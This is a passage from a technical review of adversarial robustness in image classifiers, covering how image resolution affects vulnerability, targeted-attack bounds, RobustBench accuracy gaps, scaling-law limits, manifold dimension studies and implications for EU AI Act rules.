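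This is the same scaling as for an evenly filled cube, so we can't tell from the rate at which γ falls whether geometry or the network is responsible. We can tell by enlarging images with copied pixels, because copying leaves the limit on γ unchanged. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images this way to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the networks' sensitivity to small changes per value grew in proportion to √n. The growing fragility in this experiment must have come from the networks and their training. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect until the networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size.

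The architecture also made some difference. A layer that averages k neighbouring values gives each a weight of 1/k instead of the usual, larger 1/√k, which should reduce the gradient. CIFAR-10 networks with such layers were more robust than networks that shrink the image in other ways, but less robust than the theory predicted.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, connected the weights of two-layer ReLU networks to the shape of data that occupy fewer than n dimensions. A larger gap between n and the data's own dimension doesn't reduce accuracy on such data, but it makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to changes that move an input off the data surface.

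The enlarged digits show how this can happen. With b = 2, the four pixels in a block are always equal, so the training images don't vary in three quarters of the dimensions. In a fully connected network, plain gradient descent can't change how the first layer responds to differences between pixels in a block. That response still depends on the random starting weights after training, and an attacker can exploit it.

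### The same photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels doesn't add the detail that a real higher-resolution photograph contains. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank the large originals of VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side.

The experiments used three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compressed its inputs as JPEG files and one that removed noise from them. Across the three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

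The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped once the network mislabeled the image. For each network, the researchers recorded the γ that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at each resolution. The paper reports only γ, and the ℓ2 lengths are calculated from ε = √(nγ).

| Dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
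|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | γ × 10⁵ | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | γ × 10⁵ | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | γ × 10⁵ | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

When image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side, γ fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 22-fold on ResynthDB. If the images had been enlarged by copying pixels, the limit on γ would not fall and the ℓ2 length would grow 6.25-fold. If the images were spread evenly through the cube, γ would fall 39-fold and the ℓ2 length would stay constant. All three datasets lie between these cases, and ResynthDB is closest to the evenly spread one.

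Classifiers were easier to fool on larger images when the change was measured per pixel value, but harder when it was measured by total length. On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the root-mean-square change was less than half a grey level. An attacker who had to save the altered picture in whole grey levels would probably need a larger change.

The results vary more across all the networks than among the most robust ones. On Food-30, γ fell by a factor of 5 to 28 for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On ResynthDB, it fell by a factor of 6 to about 340. For seven of the combinations on ResynthDB, the fall was steeper than in an evenly filled cube, and even the ℓ2 length shrank.

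Some differences between resolutions come from comparing different networks. On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels but a ResNet-50 at the other three sizes, which may explain part of the sharp drop at 128. The attack also gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a network, and the size of the overestimate could depend on the resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that the high-resolution networks were usually more accurate without an attack, so they may still make fewer total errors under very small changes.

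### Geometry, data or architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle what causes the trend, but the averaging argument for the enlarged digits rules out one form of the geometric explanation.

A defender with 256-pixel images can average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to a 64-pixel network. Fooling this combination takes at least as large a γ as fooling the small network alone. On Food-30 that γ would be about 31.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the best 256-pixel network withstood only 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers shrank their images by interpolation rather than block averaging, but a network trained on block averages would probably be about as robust. The limit on γ therefore can't have fallen the way the measurements did. The defender would lose some accuracy in exchange for the extra robustness, because small images contain less detail.

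The adversarial training may have contributed to the fall. At every resolution, the attack used in training took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size was the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual, no perturbation used in training was longer than 2. A perturbation of length 2 has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 grey levels in a 64 × 64 image but 0.7 in a 400 × 400 image, so the networks for larger images trained against attacks that changed each pixel value less on average. This can't be the whole explanation, since the networks with ordinary training also became more fragile.

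Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, both at 256 pixels a side and shrunk to smaller sizes. They kept the size of the training attacks per pixel value the same at every resolution. Under ordinary training, vulnerability still grew with image size. But adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the large images than on the shrunken ones, so the networks could use the extra detail.

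A larger image also gives the attacker more freedom. Any change to a small image has a counterpart with the same γ in an enlarged copy, but the enlarged copy also allows patterns too fine for the small one. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested this on a network that takes 384-pixel inputs and recognises images from an unfamiliar dataset. Attacks were harder when they had to alter the original 32-pixel images than when they could alter the enlarged versions directly. Something similar may have happened with the CLIP classifiers of 2026. They resize every image to 224 pixels, so the encoder had the same number of inputs at every resolution, yet with ordinary training γ still fell about 6.5-fold on Food-30.

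Other experiments give mixed results on how much resolution matters. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but was also poor for very small images under most attacks. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared models that describe pictures in words, with encoders that take 224-pixel or 336-pixel images. Under one attack of 4 grey levels, the captioning score fell from 116 to 87 with the smaller encoder and from 119 to 30 with the larger. At 16 grey levels, the effect of resolution depended on the task.

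The clearest evidence that higher resolution doesn't always make classifiers easier to fool comes from networks with strong adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained networks at 224 pixels and tested them at other resolutions without retraining. The table shows the results for the most robust network.

| Test resolution | Accuracy without attack | Under ℓ∞ changes of 4 grey levels | Under ℓ∞ changes of 8 grey levels |
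|---|---|---|---|
| 192 pixels | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 pixels | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 pixels | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 pixels | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 pixels | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

With changes of 4 grey levels, about 74% of the correct answers stayed correct at 224 pixels and 73% at 320, even though n had doubled. Most of the gain in robust accuracy at 256 pixels came from higher accuracy without an attack. For ℓ2 changes with γ held constant, accuracy under attack was very stable for networks with convolutional first layers, whereas the constant-length prediction implied that such changes would become much more damaging as the images grew. These results cover a narrower range of sizes than the 2026 experiment, but together with the copied-pixel tests they suggest that training determines much of the effect of resolution.

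### Forcing a chosen label

The attacks discussed so far succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, but a targeted attack must make it give one particular label, which it may assign to only a small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case by expanding a set twice, as in the general theorem for concentrated spaces.

They assume that the region with each label fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, where V₀ doesn't depend on n. Expanding the chosen label's region by

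ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to cover half of the cube. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the volume. All but a share U_c·exp(−πε²) of class c is therefore within ε₀ + ε of the chosen label.

With 30 labels of equal volume, ε₀ is 1.04 at every resolution. If γ for the untargeted attack is fixed at 10⁻⁴, ε is 1.1 at 64 pixels and 6.9 at 400. Targeting a chosen label then requires a γ 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels but only 1.3 times as large at 400, and the ratio approaches 1 as n grows.

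That happens only because a fixed γ makes ε grow like √n. Fixing the guarantee at 99% instead, with U_c = 1, gives ε = 1.21 at every resolution, and the ratio stays at 3.5.

The assumption about volumes is also doubtful, because accuracy on photographs hardly restricts how a network labels the rest of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves found that real classes occupy almost none of it. They consider the assumption reasonable because an accurate classifier should give each class a fair share of the cube, but a network might give nearly all static-like images the same label. If the volume of another label's region shrank like exp(−0.01n), the extra perturbation needed would be about 14 grey levels per value at every resolution. The bound also depends on U_c, so it is as vacuous for these images as the original cube theorem.

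In the experiments, forcing a chosen label nevertheless took only a fairly small perturbation. Averaged over target classes, the required γ was 2.2 to 3.9 times the untargeted γ, which corresponds to a perturbation roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest target classes, the ratio of targeted to untargeted γ was 3.0 to 6.5, and images from any class could in practice be changed to receive any other label.

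As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the average ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations in extremely small changes. The falling ratios on VegSeed and Food-30 agree with the theorem's general prediction, but the extra length, which is constant in the proof, changed with resolution. On Food-30, it rose from about 1.7 to 3.2.

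## Trained classifiers compared with the estimated limits

By July 2026, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of 8 grey levels. Concentration alone would allow a classifier with the same error rate to reach about 92%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the newest of which date from 2024. The table shows the most robust network in each test. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10's, divided into 100 classes.

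| Test | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Concentration allows at least | Unexplained gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 91.9% | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 93.5% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 71.0% | 26.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 grey levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 14.8 |

The ℓ2 limit is Zhang and Evans's estimate for a 5% error rate. The other three limits come from the earlier single-pixel calculation, which closely matched the best half-space for CIFAR-10 at this size of change. Nobody appears to have measured the limit for CIFAR-100 or full-size ImageNet photographs, so the limits in those two rows are rougher estimates.

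The network in the first row gets about 75 of every 100 attacked CIFAR-10 images right. It would get 6 wrong without an attack, and concentration accounts for at most 2 more, which leaves 17 errors unexplained. The true gap may be larger because the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that can miss errors. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. The estimated limit for a classifier with 8% errors fell to 82% when the errors had to be on images that people find hard to label, but even that limit would leave a gap of about 7 points.

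Adversarial training also adds errors on unperturbed images. The best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and under the single-pixel calculation, a classifier with that error rate could reach a robust accuracy of 99.3%. Most of the gap between 92% and 100% therefore comes from mistakes the robust network makes without any attack.

The leaderboard has no ℓ2 test for ImageNet and omits some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes, using a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. That is nine points above the best leaderboard entry, so scale has closed a good part of the ImageNet gap.

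### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far scale could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images from generative models, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

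Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B and E are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. For perfect synthetic images, the fit gives E = 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 90%. For images produced by one of their best generators, E was 0.56, and the same line gives a maximum of about 84%.

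Progress towards the ceiling is slow. The exponents imply that ten times as much computation, divided optimally between network size and data, removes only about a quarter of the loss above E. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%, up from the previous record of 71.1%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

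That estimate extrapolates over more than eight orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so it is weak evidence of what other methods could achieve. The record has improved only slightly since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10, and the 75.3% entry in Bunzel's list uses the same architecture with an added filter that suppresses small variations in its internal features.

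More data doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of change either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the model with the lowest failure rate on a standard set of corrupted photographs, 9.6%, was trained on 142 million images, while models trained on about 22 billion images failed on 17% to 38% of the photographs.

### Attacked images that no longer show their original class

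Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team also labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network, and on average they gave about 64% of the images their original label. If they had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.5%, close to the projected ceiling. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, would have scored 85.3% by the same calculation.

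The human score is a rough estimate from three people who already knew the dataset. It is likely too high because it is based on the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might succeed against them more often.

People failed on some of these images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such patterns, so the attacker probably has to alter shapes that people also rely on. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changes of 8 grey levels can blur part of an animal into the background or make it look like a different animal.

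Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid. For each of these, at most one of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, and no person chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same new label as the network. Truth proximity fails for such an image because its correct label has changed. The benchmark still uses the old label, so it counts the network's correct answer as an error.

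A classifier that always recognised what an image showed after the attack could therefore lose up to 7.3 points on these images because their labels are outdated. Its score of about 93% would be close to the 92% that concentration allows, but only by coincidence, since the 92% comes from the errors a classifier already makes. The number of invalid images would differ for another network, and some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

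Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The difference stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the network does so much worse than people, though they may make a perfect score impossible.

They also weaken the evidence that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated. Two training images from different classes cannot be made identical by changing each by less than about 27 grey levels. But if a change of 8 grey levels can turn a horse into a convincing deer, the full classes are closer together than the training images are, and a classifier perfectly robust to changes of this size may be impossible.

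### The dimension of a network's classes

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use high-dimensional geometry but do not claim that every classifier must fail. They study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set has far more dimensions than the set of natural images people put in the class. If the network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction of pixel space, any picture of a dog will be close to some input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

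To sample the set, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured the samples' participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A second method estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

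The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust network. The researchers found the same trend on ImageNet, where the ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images.

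Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link to distance with a simple model. Suppose the set is a flat sheet of d dimensions that extends far enough across the cube. Two random values between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6, and only the n − d directions perpendicular to the sheet matter. The mean squared distance from a random point to the sheet is then

(n − d)/6.

For n = 3,072, this corresponds to a distance of about 22.6 if d = 20 and 1.4 if d = 3,060. A set of limited size can be much further away. In the paper's example, a solid ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is still about 7 from a typical random point. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, however, often need changes of only about 0.1, so high dimension is not enough to explain the networks' fragility.

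Unlike the 2018 theorems, the hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to the dimension of the network's own sets. Training can change that dimension, but it cannot change n, which the size of the image fixes, or the low dimension of the data. The cube theorem still applies to the random noise from which the sampling starts. If a network confidently assigned a tenth of the cube to one class, 99% of noise images would be within 1.44 of that region. A network can avoid this by not classifying noise confidently, and the confident regions of the more robust networks were indeed further from the noise.

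The participation ratio, however, may mostly reflect how little the noise had to change, so its correlation with distance partly results from how the samples were made. If a tiny change makes an ordinary network confident about any noise image, the samples are still almost pure noise. A million unaltered noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at this size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, nearly the same as the values for ordinary networks.

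The comparison with people is also uneven, because the samples of the network's set came from noise and those of the human set came from photographs. People still see a cat after a slight change in any of the 3,072 directions, so strictly speaking, the full set of inputs they call cats also has 3,072 dimensions. The correlation with robust accuracy doesn't show which causes the other, because adversarial training could produce both.

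The samples are better evidence of an important change. For one of the most robust networks, samples from the "deer", "dog" and "horse" sets, which had participation ratios of 80 to 140, looked recognisably like those animals. Samples from sets with high ratios looked like noise.

Even robust networks disagree with people about unusual pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four robust ImageNet networks gave different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to split it from another. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so the average across networks had to be about 50%. Better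 evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### What the theorems imply for regulation

Bastounis and colleagues argue that general, unquantified rules on AI reliability "must acknowledge the existence of inevitability results". Their example is the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as healthcare, infrastructure and law enforcement. They quote a requirement that such systems be "resilient as regards to attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The wording comes from amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the Act was final.

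Their argument is strongest against a rule that demands resilience without specifying how large a change a classifier must withstand or how often it may fail. No classifier can withstand unlimited changes, and the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of images under a standard attack. A regulator can see that from the test results without needing a theorem.

The theorems are much weaker as an excuse for a particular system. They apply only if its inputs concentrate or have a low density ceiling, and nobody has verified this for the systems the Act regulates, many of which don't classify images. Where researchers have measured concentration, it explained little of the failure. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% for a leading network in 2019 to 75% for later networks, so a supplier who called the 2019 figure inevitable would have been wrong. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge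 a gap between the rigorous results and practice, and expect future theorems to have more realistic assumptions that are easier to check.

Some of the other results reviewed concern particular networks and may matter more to a regulator. One is a proof that for any given network size, there are well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Another is a proof that two perfectly accurate networks can have almost identical weights even though only one is robust. An accuracy test can't tell such networks apart, and a small update may invalidate the results of an earlier robustness test.
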